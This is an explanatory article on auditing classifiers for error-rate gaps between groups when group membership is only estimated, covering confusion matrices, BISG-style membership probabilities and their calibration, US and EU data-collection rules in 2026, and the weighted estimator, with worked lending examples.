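# Measuring a classifier's error rates across groups when group membership is only a probability

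## Comparing a classifier's error rates between groups

A classifier is a computer model that sorts cases into classes, usually two, such as spam or not spam, default or repayment. It may make more mistakes on some groups of people than on others. Auditors check for this with disaggregated evaluation, which means measuring the model's performance separately for each group and comparing the results. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) point out that several of the best-known studies of unfair algorithms used this method. One is Buolamwini and Gebru's Gender Shades study, which found that commercial gender classifiers made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other groups.

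The group-wise model performance disparity, or gap, is the difference between groups in some measure of how well the model performs. Anyone who knows each person's group can calculate it with a few divisions. Often, though, nobody has recorded the groups, and the auditor has only a membership probability for each person, which is an estimated chance of belonging to a group. BISG (Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding), for example, estimates these probabilities from surname and address. Methods that use these probabilities modify the calculation for known groups, so that calculation comes first.

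### The confusion matrix and the rates it yields

Suppose a lender tests a new default-prediction model on 2,000 past borrowers and already knows which of them repaid. Y is 1 for a borrower who defaulted and 0 for one who repaid. Ŷ is 1 if the model flags the borrower as a likely defaulter and 0 if it does not. A confusion matrix is a table that shows how many borrowers have each of the four combinations of Y and Ŷ.

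| | Flagged (Ŷ = 1) | Not flagged (Ŷ = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulted (Y = 1) | 340 true positives | 60 false negatives | 400 |
| Repaid (Y = 0) | 160 false positives | 1,440 true negatives | 1,600 |
| Total | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |

"Positive" here means only that the model put the person in class 1. For a borrower it is bad news.

Auditors draw several rates from these counts. They differ mostly in the denominator, that is, in whom they count as the relevant population.

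| Measure | Counts those who | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | repaid but drew a flag | all who repaid | 160 / 1,600 = 10% |
| False negative rate | defaulted without a flag | all who defaulted | 60 / 400 = 15% |
| Positive predictive value | defaulted and drew a flag | all with a flag | 340 / 500 = 68% |
| Selection rate | drew a flag | everyone | 500 / 2,000 = 25% |
| Overall error rate | drew the wrong prediction | everyone | 220 / 2,000 = 11% |

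The 160 wrongly flagged borrowers are 10% of the people who repaid, 32% of the people who were flagged and 8% of everyone. A careless writer could call any of these figures "the false positive rate", but only the 10% is the chance that someone who would have repaid is flagged, which is what the term means.

Sources also differ in how they code the classes. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) also uses lending as its running example, but codes approval as Ŷ = 1 and repayment as Y = 1. Under that coding, a creditworthy applicant whom the lender turns away is a false negative. A reader comparing figures from two audits therefore needs to know how the classes are coded in each.

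### One matrix for each group

To compare groups, the auditor builds a separate matrix for each. Let A be a person's true group, 1 or 0, and suppose the 2,000 borrowers are split evenly between the two groups.

| | Group 1 | Group 0 | Gap (group 1 minus group 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulted, flagged | 150 | 190 | |
| Defaulted, not flagged | 50 | 10 | |
| Repaid, flagged | 100 | 60 | |
| Repaid, not flagged | 700 | 740 | |
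| Selection rate | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| False positive rate | 12.5% | 7.5% | +5 points |
| False negative rate | 25% | 5% | +20 points |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 76% | −16 points |
| Overall error rate | 15% | 7% | +8 points |

The model flags 250 people in each group, so a lender that compared only selection rates would find no difference. But 100 of the people flagged in group 1 repaid, compared with 60 in group 0, and the model misses five times as many defaulters in group 1. Each group contains exactly 200 defaulters, so different default rates cannot explain these gaps. In group 1, the model is worse at telling borrowers who repay from those who default.

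Two groups can also have the same error rates but different selection rates and predictive values. Suppose that 400 people in a group of 1,000 default, and that the model has the same false positive rate (7.5%) and false negative rate (5%) as in group 0. It then flags 380 defaulters and 45 people who repay. The selection rate is 42.5%, compared with 25% in group 0, and the positive predictive value is 89%, compared with 76%, although someone who repays runs the same risk of being flagged in either group. The share of defaulters in a group affects its selection rate and predictive values but need not affect its false positive and false negative rates. Kallus and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer false positive and false negative rates when asking whether equally qualified people get equal treatment. They interpret a gap in predictive value as a difference in how much benefit of the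 doubt each group receives.

Written out, the standard estimator of the false positive rate in group a is

FPR(a) = Σᵢ 1[Aᵢ = a] · 1[Yᵢ = 0] · 1[Ŷᵢ = 1] ÷ Σᵢ 1[Aᵢ = a] · 1[Yᵢ = 0]

The sums run over everyone in the data. The indicator 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false, so 1[Aᵢ = a] counts each person fully in their own group and not at all in the other. For group 1 the formula gives 100 ÷ 800, or 12.5%. The other rates have the same form. For the false negative rate, the auditor replaces Yᵢ = 0 with Yᵢ = 1 and Ŷᵢ = 1 with Ŷᵢ = 0. For the selection rate, the auditor drops the conditions on Y.

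The condition on Y in the denominator is easy to omit. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a paper from LinkedIn, presents a formula as the standard false positive rate estimator, but its denominator counts everyone in the group. The formula therefore gives the share of all members who receive a false positive, which in the example is 10% for group 1 and 6% for group 0, so the gap shrinks from 5 percentage points to 4. Worse, the group with 400 defaulters would get 4.5% against group 0's 6%, even though their true false positive rates are identical.

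An auditor can state a gap as a difference or as a ratio. The false positive rates above differ by 5 points and have a ratio of 1.67 to 1. Replacing a rate with its complement changes only the sign of the difference. For example, the false negative gap is +20 points, and the gap in the true positive rate, the share of defaulters whom the model catches, is −20 points. But it can change the size of a ratio. Group 1's false negative rate is five times group 0's (25% against 5%), while its true positive rate is 79% of group 0's (75% against 95%), and both ratios describe the same 60 missed defaulters.

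No formula determines how large a gap in error rates is too large, and Kallus and colleagues say that depends on the legal and ethical context. They distinguish two theories in US discrimination law. Disparate treatment means, roughly, treating someone differently on purpose because of their group. Disparate impact means that a policy neutral on its face harms one group more than another. A model that never receives race as an input will often avoid disparate treatment but may still have a disparate impact, so its effects on each group need to be measured.

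Even with perfect labels, measured error rates can be unreliable, because splitting the data can leave few people in some groups. In a hospital dataset that Herlihy and colleagues use, 5,000 diabetes patients include 620 women over 80 but only 6 Hispanic women over 80. Of the 32 combinations of gender, age band and race, 8 have fewer than 10 patients. If no patients in a group returned to hospital, the group's false negative rate is undefined because its denominator is zero.

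### Why the group labels are often missing

In US consumer lending, the main obstacle is legal. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about their race, sex, religion, colour or national origin. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that issues the regulation, sets out the ban in *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*. A lender may ask in order to test its own compliance, provided it tells applicants that they need not answer. It may also collect information that a court or an enforcement agency orders it to collect. But lenders ordinarily have no record of anyone's race for credit cards, car loans and student loans.

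Mortgages are the large exception, because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires lenders to ask for ethnicity, race and sex, whether the application comes in person, by post, by telephone or online. The instructions in the CFPB's *Appendix B to Part 1003* state that lenders cannot make applicants answer, and many applicants do not. Fortune's *Banks are omitting data about race from home loans* (2024) reported a complaint from the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, a non-profit, that the gaps had become serious, largely because online applicants can opt out. (Fortune's article says that applicants must answer in person and by phone, but the instructions require only that the lender ask.) The coalition responded by dropping every record without demographic data from its calculations of lending by race. This common remedy is safe only if the people who decline resemble the people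 who answer.

Health care has a similar problem with different causes. Kallus and colleagues, citing work from 2011, write that health plans and providers lack race and ethnicity data on most of their enrollees and patients. The data is expensive to collect, and some patients withhold it for fear of discrimination.

Technology companies mostly depend on users to volunteer their demographic data. At LinkedIn, which has since built an audit system around membership probabilities, Badrinarayanan and colleagues reported in 2024 that about 6% of US members had stated their race or ethnicity in the company's survey, and that those members were not a random sample. The company considered correcting for this by modelling who chooses to answer, but decided that the corrected figures would be too unreliable to base decisions on.

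In the lending example, suppose that 10% of borrowers state their group, but wrongly flagged borrowers in group 1 do so at half that rate because they have less reason to trust the lender. Among the group 1 borrowers who repaid, 5 of the 100 with a flag answer and 70 of the 700 without one. Their apparent false positive rate is 5 ÷ 75, or 6.7%, while group 0's is still 7.5%. An auditor who used only these answers would conclude that the model slightly favours group 1, when group 1's true rate is 5 points higher than group 0's. A bigger survey with the same pattern of answers would give the same wrong result.

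### The collection rules in late 2026

US rules on credit discrimination changed substantially in 2026, but lenders still generally may not ask applicants about group membership. On April 22 the CFPB published amendments to Regulation B, which took effect on July 21. The amendments delete every reference to disparate impact, or the "effects test", according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. The law firm adds that courts may not accept the agency's reading of the statute. On October 29 the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued to stop the changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). That source is a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. Law360's *CFPB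 Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this was the second such suit.

A lender outside the mortgage market is still not allowed to routinely ask about race, and the regulation no longer contains the theory under which the lender might have been held responsible for a gap that a race-blind model produced. Mortgage data, however, are still being released. The CFPB's *2025 HMDA Data on Mortgage Lending Now Available* announced loan-level files for each reporting institution.

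Small-business lending will eventually yield some labels too. Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act directs the CFPB to have lenders collect data on applications from small businesses, including those owned by women or minorities. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*, a narrowed rule took effect on June 30, 2026, with a single compliance date of January 1, 2028. Reporting starts in 2029. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Narrower Version of Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule* lists what the CFPB removed from the 2023 version, including the detailed race and ethnicity subcategories. The CFPB will also no longer treat a low response rate as automatic evidence that a lender discouraged applicants from answering, a change that is unlikely to raise the response rate.

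The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets organisations process "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion and health, only on narrow grounds. The AI Act of 2024 added a ground for detecting and correcting discriminatory effects, but only for providers (developers) of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The new Article 4a in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extends this ground to providers of other AI systems and models, and to deployers, the organisations that put a system to use. This amending regulation has been in force since July 27, 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

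Under these conditions, an organisation may process sensitive data only when strictly necessary, and must record why other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. It must pseudonymise the sensitive data, control and document access, and delete the data once it has corrected the problem or the retention period ends. No other party may receive or access the data, which appears to rule out giving the labels to an outside auditor. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, nonetheless complained in its June *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the package weakens or complicates the safeguards on such data. According to the amending regulation's preamble, the conditions are the same as before, so any loosening seems to come from how many organisations can now invoke them.

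The amendment permits organisations to collect labels, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it does not require them to look for discriminatory effects. Article 10 of the Act does require this of providers of high-risk systems, but the amendment postpones that obligation to December 2, 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses and to August 2, 2028 for those that fall under EU product-safety law. Article 4a leaves open whether an ethnicity probability computed from a surname counts as the "other data" that an organisation must consider first or is itself sensitive data that needs the same justification, a distinction that matters to anyone without labels.

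## What a probability of group membership means

An auditor without group labels often still has names and addresses. In the United States, the usual way to turn these into membership probabilities is BISG, which began in health care. *Using the Census Bureau's Surname List to Improve Estimates of Race/Ethnicity* (Elliott, Morrison and colleagues, 2009) described it as a tool for health plans that want to study disparities but have not recorded their members' race. BISG gives each person six probabilities that add up to 1. *De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) describes these as the chances that the person self-identifies as Hispanic or as one of five non-Hispanic groups: white, Black, Asian American or Pacific Islander, American Indian or Alaska Native, and multiracial.

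### From a surname and an address to a probability

BISG needs two tables, both from the census. The first gives the share of people with each surname who belong to each group. The second gives the share of each group's members who live in each area, such as a census tract or ZIP code. With two groups, a surname s and an area g, Bayes' rule gives

P(A = 1 | s, g) = P(s, g | A = 1) · P(A = 1) ÷ [P(s, g | A = 1) · P(A = 1) + P(s, g | A = 0) · P(A = 0)]

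No public table contains P(s, g | A), because that would require a count of people by surname, area and race all at once. BISG avoids the problem by assuming that surname and location are independent within each group, so that P(s, g | A) = P(s | A) · P(g | A). Since P(s | A) · P(A) equals P(A | s) · P(s), and P(s) then appears in every term and cancels, the formula becomes

P(A = 1 | s, g) = P(A = 1 | s) · P(g | A = 1) ÷ [P(A = 1 | s) · P(g | A = 1) + P(A = 0 | s) · P(g | A = 0)]

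Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group 1 and the other 40% to group 0. Suppose also that 1 in 1,000 members of group 1 live in a certain neighbourhood, compared with 3 in 1,000 members of group 0. For someone with that surname and address, the term for group 1 is 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0006 and the term for group 0 is 0.4 × 0.003 = 0.0012. The probability that this person belongs to group 1 is therefore 0.0006 ÷ (0.0006 + 0.0012), or 33%. The odds of group 1 are 3 to 2 based on the surname alone, and the neighbourhood divides them by three, to 1 to 2.

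The share of a group that lives in an area is easily confused with the share of the area's residents who belong to the group. If group 1 is 10% of the country, it makes up only 3.6% of this neighbourhood. An analyst who multiplied the surname odds by the odds among residents would count group 1's rarity twice and get about 5% instead of 33%. The version of the formula in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) starts from residents' shares, so it divides by the group's national share.

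BIFSG adds the first name as one more factor, P(f | A). If the person's first name is twice as common in group 1 as in group 0, the odds rise from 1:2 to 1:1, and the probability from 33% to 50%. This requires the stronger assumption that first name, surname and location are independent of one another within each group. Dasanaike and Imai think this is probably false, particularly among Asian Americans, whose ethnic groups have their own typical pairings of first and last names.

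First-name data used to be scarce. *Trends in Missing Race and Ethnicity Information After Imputation in HealthCare.gov Marketplace*, for example, used 4,250 first names from mortgage applications made in 2007 and 2010. In April 2026 the U.S. Census Bureau published *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census*, its first table of first names since the 1990 census. It covers 53,615 first names and 156,621 last names, all of which occur at least 100 times.

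### Errors in the tables and in the assumption

About 10% of Americans have a surname too rare for the table. The usual BISG software gives them the national racial distribution in place of a surname probability. The surname then cancels out of the formula, so each of these people gets the racial make-up of their neighbourhood. Dasanaike and Imai found that this affected 16 to 18% of Asian voters and 10 to 12% of Hispanic voters in North Carolina and Florida, compared with 6 to 11% of white voters.

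The census also contains errors of its own. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, list undercounts of minority groups, births, deaths and moves since the count, and the random noise that the Census Bureau adds to protect privacy. (The noise is visible in the Bureau's research files for names, where some of the counts are negative.)

Newer variants of BISG address these problems. In 2022 Imai and colleagues introduced fBISG, which allows for measurement error in the census surname counts and adds names from the voter files of six Southern states. Dasanaike and Imai's eBISG handles rare names using embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes so that similar names get similar numbers. They trained a neural network to predict race from the embeddings of listed names, then applied it to unlisted ones. A second version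 uses the full name and was trained on two million voters in four Southern states who had reported their race. Among North Carolina voters with unlisted surnames, the average error in estimating a census tract's Hispanic share was 12.2 percentage points with standard BISG and 3.0 with the full-name version. In Florida, which has a larger Hispanic population than the states in the training data, the error fell less, from 8.1 points to 5.3.

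Better tables do not help where the independence assumption fails. Greengard and Gelman (2023), in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, point out that Korean surnames are common in Fort Lee, New Jersey, while across the river in Manhattan an Asian surname is much more likely to be Chinese. To measure the resulting error, they built a version of BISG from Florida's voter file, where voters report their race, and tested it on the same voters, so the inputs were exact and the assumption was the only source of error. BISG still underestimated the number of Hispanic voters in 88% of counties, and by at least 25% in nearly half of all counties. The results for Asian and Pacific Islander voters were similar.

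Their remedy is raking, a standard survey method that rescales estimates until they add up to known totals. The totals here are the number of voters with each surname in each county, from the voter file, and the racial make-up of the state's voters, from a federal survey. In a separate test that started from census data, raking cut the mean absolute error in Florida from 10% to 4%. To use raking on a company's customers, an auditor needs equivalent totals for those customers.

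### Accuracy, certainty and calibration

People who call membership probabilities "good" may mean that they are accurate, certain, or calibrated. Probabilities are accurate, in the sense used here, if they tend to be higher for members of a group than for non-members. They are certain if they are close to 0 or 1. They are calibrated if, among people with probability p, a share p are members.

The usual measure of accuracy is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which medical papers often call the concordance statistic, or C-statistic. The curve plots the share of members above a cut-off against the share of non-members above it, for every possible cut-off. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen member has a higher probability of membership than a randomly chosen non-member, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

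Suppose a town has two districts, North and South, with 1,000 people each. Group 1 makes up 70% of North and 30% of South, and the auditor knows only which district each person lives in. Here are four ways to assign each person a probability of belonging to group 1.

| Probability in North | Probability in South | AUC | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.70 | Yes |
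| 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.70 | No: they add up to 500 members, not 1,000 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.70 | No: 30% of people with probability 1 are not members |

The probabilities in the first row are perfectly calibrated but as uncertain as possible. Exactly half the town belongs to group 1, so 0.5 is correct for the town as a whole, but an auditor could not use it to compare the groups because everyone would count equally towards both. The last row assigns everyone to a group with complete certainty and is wrong about 600 people. The last three rows have the same AUC because AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities.

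Scores from machine-learning models often rank people well without being calibrated. In *ℓBISG*, Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) trained models to predict whether a name belongs on a list of typically Asian surnames. "Lee" was on the list, so it and similar names got high scores, but most Florida voters with that surname are white or Black. The score reflects how much a name resembles those on the list and doesn't account for how few Asian voters Florida has.

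### Calibrated for which population?

Even a well-calibrated national probability can be wrong for a company's users. The person above has a 33% probability of belonging to group 1. Suppose members of group 1 are half as likely as members of group 0 to use a certain app. Among the app's users with that surname and neighbourhood, the odds of belonging to group 1 are then 1:4 instead of 1:2, so the correct probability is 20%.

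McCartan and colleagues recommend replacing each group's national share with its share of the population under study, if the analyst knows it. This works when the app's users in each group have the same mix of surnames and neighbourhoods as other members of that group. It does not work if the app attracts mainly recent immigrants or mainly people in rich suburbs. The study of HealthCare.gov enrolment went further and calibrated its probabilities to what enrollees reported about themselves. This is possible only where many people have answered, and any difference between those who answer and those who do not carries over into the probabilities.

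BISG's accuracy can also vary with age and income. Badrinarayanan and colleagues cite evidence that it does worse for younger people, possibly because the census data is old. Dasanaike and Imai found that among voters with unlisted surnames, standard BISG made its largest errors for white voters in the poorest neighbourhoods and for Black and Hispanic voters in the richest. A lender with mostly affluent customers would therefore be using the probabilities where they are least accurate for Black and Hispanic borrowers. Replacing the generic surname probability with one based on the full name removed much of this pattern.

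Error rates create a further difficulty because each is calculated only among people with a particular outcome, and a probability that is calibrated overall can be wrong for those people. Suppose 900 borrowers each have a one-third probability of being in group 1, and 300 of them are in it. If 20% of group 1 and 10% of group 0 default, there are 60 defaulters in each group. Group 1 then makes up half of the defaulters and about 31% of the repayers, so the probability of one third is wrong for both.

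| | Group 1 | Group 0 | True share in group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 900 | 300 | 600 | 33% |
| Defaulted | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| Repaid | 240 | 540 | 31% |

BISG estimates the probability that a person with a given name and address belongs to a group. Default carries extra information about membership, so these probabilities can be wrong among defaulters even when the surname table and the independence assumption are sound. Wastvedt and colleagues therefore measure the error in the probabilities separately for each combination of outcome and prediction. For a false negative rate, for example, they compare the average probability with the true share of members among defaulters the model missed, and again among those it caught. An auditor without group labels cannot make either comparison, and a calibration test on the general population cannot replace them.

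### Validation by group

Elliott and colleagues tested BISG on 1,921,133 members of a national health plan who had reported their race. The AUC was 0.95 for Hispanic members, 0.94 for Asian and Pacific Islander members, and 0.93 for both white and Black members. Native American and multiracial identities remained hard to predict from surname and address.

The 2026 paper *Trends in medical debt in the United States by imputed borrower race* still gives these figures as the accuracy of BISG for "borrowers", although they came from health-plan members in 2009.

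*Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues, 2025) applied BIFSG to records from primary care practices in all 50 states. It found that BIFSG predicted individual patients' race relatively accurately but did not significantly reduce errors in the measured disparities across all the health outcomes studied. *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes Associated With Race*, a 2025 study of hospital births, cites AUC values of 0.93 to 0.97 for the four largest groups. It left out American Indian, Alaska Native and multiracial patients because there were too few.

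Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, used 2020 census data to compute BIFSG probabilities for 1.85 million North Carolina voters, then compared each voter's most likely group with the one the voter had reported. The two matched for 86% of the voters whom BIFSG rated most likely white, 74% in the Black and Hispanic categories, 67% in the Asian category and 20% in "Others". BIFSG looks less accurate when voters are grouped by what they reported, since the paper's counts imply that it rated 32% of self-reported Black voters as most likely white.

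When a group is small, people with high scores can still be unlikely to belong to it, even if the AUC is high. Suppose a group makes up 1% of 10,000 people, and 90% of its members and 10% of everyone else score above a cut-off. Of the 1,080 people above the cut-off, only 90, or 8%, are members.

The latest evidence on calibration for voters is fairly reassuring. Dasanaike and Imai compared BISG, BIFSG and their own three methods on two million voters in North Carolina and Florida. All five were reasonably well calibrated across all voters together, and the full-name version was best. The order changed among people with unlisted surnames, where BIFSG had the best calibration for Black voters. Chasalow and colleagues report that average probabilities from ordinary BISG in Florida came within 1.4 percentage points of the true white share of voters and 0.8 points of the Black share.

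### What counts as membership

Suppose a woman has a probability of 0.5 of being Black and 0.5 of being white. Under BISG's definitions, this means that she identifies as one or the other and the auditor does not know which. It does not mean that she has one Black and one white parent, because the six categories are mutually exclusive and "multiracial" is one of them. A woman who identifies as both should ideally have a multiracial probability of 1.

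In practice, BISG is poor at identifying multiracial people, so many of them get split probabilities, and the auditor cannot tell whether a split reflects mixed identity or uncertainty about a single identity. If each person counts in proportion to their probability, the woman contributes half of her result to each group. That may be reasonable if she has a mixed identity, but if she identifies only as Black, it misdescribes her and can be right only on average across many people with the same probabilities.

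A single multiracial category can also be too crude to be informative. In *Differences in COVID-19 Hospitalizations by Self-Reported Race and Ethnicity in a Hospital*, a Honolulu study, 44% of the 847 people surveyed listed more than one race or ethnicity. They named 3.1 on average, and one named ten. Assigning these people a single race causes different problems. *Misracialization of Indigenous people in population health and mortality studies* warns that methods for doing this affect American Indian and Alaska Native people most, because a larger proportion of them identify with more than one race.

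The broad categories also hide differences within them. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of Korean American and Indian American borrowers who repay, and wrongly flags 15% of the first group and 5% of the second. The combined rate is 10%. If the rate for white borrowers is also 10%, an audit comparing Asian and white borrowers finds no gap, and better probabilities would only make that result more precise. In *Census Bureau Releases 2020 Census Population for More Than 200 New Detailed* (2023), the U.S. Census Bureau announced counts for 270 detailed race groups, including 104 within the white category. Lebanese is one of those 104, so BISG normally counts Lebanese Americans as white.

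Coarse categories also make the probabilities less accurate. McCartan and colleagues explain that an Asian American named Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States and to have a higher income. Surname and location are therefore related within the Asian category, but BISG assumes they are independent within each category. Among Indian Americans alone, the name Gupta would carry less information about location.

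Finer categories normally require a table of surnames for each one, and few exist. The variant from Chasalow and colleagues, ℓBISG, starts with short lists of typical names for each group, which a language model can generate. It uses embeddings to sort names into clusters, including names that aren't on the lists, and compares how common each cluster is in different places with how large each group is there. If a cluster is more common where the Korean share of the population is higher, but not where the Indian share is, its names are probably Korean. A regression across places estimates how common each cluster is within each group, and Bayes' rule converts these estimates into probabilities of group membership. The method needs groups that live in different places, and if there are no local population figures for the groups, it depends much more on the quality of the lists. Tests on Chinese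 and Japanese residents in the 1900 US census and on religious sects in Lebanon's voter registry gave good results.

An auditor also has to decide whether a group means the people who identify as members or the people others perceive as members. Wastvedt and colleagues treat self-report as the gold standard, and BISG aims to predict it. But a landlord who turns someone away acts on how they perceive that person. Badrinarayanan and colleagues note that Airbnb's Project Lighthouse therefore uses perceived race to measure whether hosts accept bookings from guests of different races at different rates. For a credit model that receives neither a name nor a photograph, self-identification seems more natural, though the model may still respond to an address or work history that reflects how others have treated the applicant.

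The two definitions can produce quite different groups. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* describes a study of 24 states and Puerto Rico in which existing datasets had misclassified more than 80% of people who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native. The datasets had assigned race in various ways, including by algorithm. Validation can have the same problem, because the "true" labels may be somebody else's judgement. In the study of birth notes, for instance, administrative staff recorded the patients' race.

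### Other sources of probabilities

For gender, the usual proxy is the first name. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) includes national counts of first names by sex, and the share of people with a given name who are female can serve as a membership probability. This probability has the same weakness as a national BISG probability, because in a company where men outnumber women nine to one, a name that is evenly split nationally probably belongs to a man. The counts also record sex as one of two categories, which may not match a person's gender identity.

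Language is another proxy for ethnicity. *Decreasing missingness in race and ethnicity data by inclusion of preferred language* used it to fill gaps in patients' records, but only when at least 60 patients spoke the language and at least 75% of the speakers with known ethnicity belonged to the expected category.

Classifiers can also estimate group membership from faces, voices or writing. Lee and Velez, cited by Dasanaike and Imai, combined BISG with a neural network that analyses photographs to predict the race of elected officials. Such a network typically produces scores that add up to 1, like probabilities, but checking whether they are calibrated requires comparing them with known labels. The labels also determine what the scores mean. If annotators labelled the training photographs by looking at them, the network estimates how similar annotators would classify a person from a photograph,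 which may differ from how that person identifies.

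## The weighted estimator and the standard comparison it extends

An auditor who has a membership probability for each person can put it into the standard formula for a group's error rate, where the yes-or-no group label would normally go. This gives the weighted estimator. For the false positive rate of group 1 it is

FPR_w(1) = Σᵢ pᵢ · 1[Yᵢ = 0] · 1[Ŷᵢ = 1] ÷ Σᵢ pᵢ · 1[Yᵢ = 0]

Here pᵢ is the probability that person i belongs to group 1. For group 0, the auditor uses 1 − pᵢ. A person with pᵢ = 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a person in group 1's rate and 0.3 of a person in group 0's, and the auditor never assigns anyone to a group.

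Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, proposed this estimator for comparing loan approval rates between races when the lender has no record of anyone's race. The usual method at the time assigned each person to a group whose probability passed a cut-off and left out people who passed it for no group, whereas the weighted estimator keeps everyone. (The formula printed in the paper has a slip. It uses the same group's probability for both groups, so a programmer who copied it exactly would always find a gap of zero.)

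Later work describes the same estimator in different terms. McCartan and colleagues call it the "weighting" estimator. In *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics with Probabilistic Protected Features*, Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023) call it the "probabilistic" estimator. In *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, a newer account of LinkedIn's audit system, Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) describe replacing "hard indicators" with "soft indicators".

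### When the probabilities are all 0 or 1

If the auditor knows everyone's group, pᵢ is 1 for members of group 1 and 0 for everyone else. It therefore equals the indicator 1[Aᵢ = 1], and the weighted formula becomes the standard one.

In the lending example, the 800 members of group 1 who repaid then have a weight of 1 and the 800 in group 0 who repaid have a weight of 0, so the formula again gives 12.5% (100 ÷ 800) for group 1. For group 0, the weights swap and the formula again gives 7.5%.

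An auditor can also combine stated and estimated group membership. A borrower who stated their group gets a weight of 0 or 1, and the others get probabilities from a method such as BISG. Those probabilities must be accurate for the people who did not state their group, who may differ from other people with the same names and addresses.

### A running example

A new town has two districts, again called North and South, each with 1,000 people whose true outcome is negative. The model wrongly flags 50 of these people in North and 150 in South. Group 1 makes up 20% of them in North and 80% in South. The auditor knows only each person's district, so p is 0.2 for everyone in North and 0.8 for everyone in South.

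The false positive rate excludes the town's residents whose true outcome is positive, so the probabilities need to be correct among the residents with negative outcomes. Elzayn and colleagues make this a condition of their results. They define the probability as the chance of group membership given both the proxy variables and the event that determines who is counted, which for the false positive rate is Y = 0. As the previous section showed, a probability that is correct for all residents may not meet this condition.

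| | North | South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a negative outcome | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Probability of group 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
| Group 1's weight among all negatives | 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 | 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 | 1,000 |
| Group 1's weight among the wrongly flagged | 0.2 × 50 = 10 | 0.8 × 150 = 120 | 130 |
| Group 0's weight among all negatives | 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 | 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 | 1,000 |
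| Group 0's weight among the wrongly flagged | 0.8 × 50 = 40 | 0.2 × 150 = 30 | 70 |

The two weighted false positive rates are

FPR_w(1) = (10 + 120) ÷ (200 + 800) = 130 ÷ 1,000 = 13%

FPR_w(0) = (40 + 30) ÷ (800 + 200) = 70 ÷ 1,000 = 7%

The weighted estimate of the gap is therefore 6 percentage points.

The denominator for group 1 estimates how many people with negative outcomes belong to group 1. Researchers also commonly add up probabilities just to estimate a group's size. *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers’ compensation claims rates*, for example, estimates the racial make-up of claimants in Washington State by summing BISG probabilities across claimants.

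The numerator estimates how many of the 200 wrongly flagged people belong to group 1. It counts 10 of the 50 in North and 120 of the 150 in South, based on group 1's share of each district. The auditor does not know which group each person actually belongs to. If more than 10 of the 50 in North belong to group 1, the estimate for North is too low.

The false positive rate is 5% in North and 15% in South, a difference of 10 points. The estimated gap between the groups is smaller because each group has members in both districts. Group 1 has 20% of its people in North and 80% in South, so its estimated false positive rate is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 15% = 13%.

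The two groups' weighted counts should always add up to the actual counts, because each person's weights sum to 1. Here the weighted counts of wrongly flagged people add up to 130 + 70 = 200. If the total were different, the auditor would know the code had a mistake.

### One formula for the common rates

Wastvedt and colleagues give a general form that covers all the rates in the first section. It uses two functions of Y and Ŷ, each equal to 1 or 0 for every person. The function h₁ selects who counts, and h₂ selects the result that the auditor is measuring. With pᵢ(a) for the probability that person i belongs to group a, the weighted estimator of any such rate is

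M_w(a) = Σᵢ pᵢ(a) · h₁(Yᵢ, Ŷᵢ) · h₂(Yᵢ, Ŷᵢ) ÷ Σᵢ pᵢ(a) · h₁(Yᵢ, Ŷᵢ)

| Measure | h₁ | Who counts | h₂ | Result measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | Y | true outcome positive | 1 − Ŷ | no flag |
| False positive rate | 1 − Y | true outcome negative | Ŷ | flag |
| Positive predictive value | Ŷ | flagged | Y | true outcome positive |
| Negative predictive value | 1 − Ŷ | not flagged | 1 − Y | true outcome negative |
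| Selection rate | 1 | everyone | Ŷ | flag |
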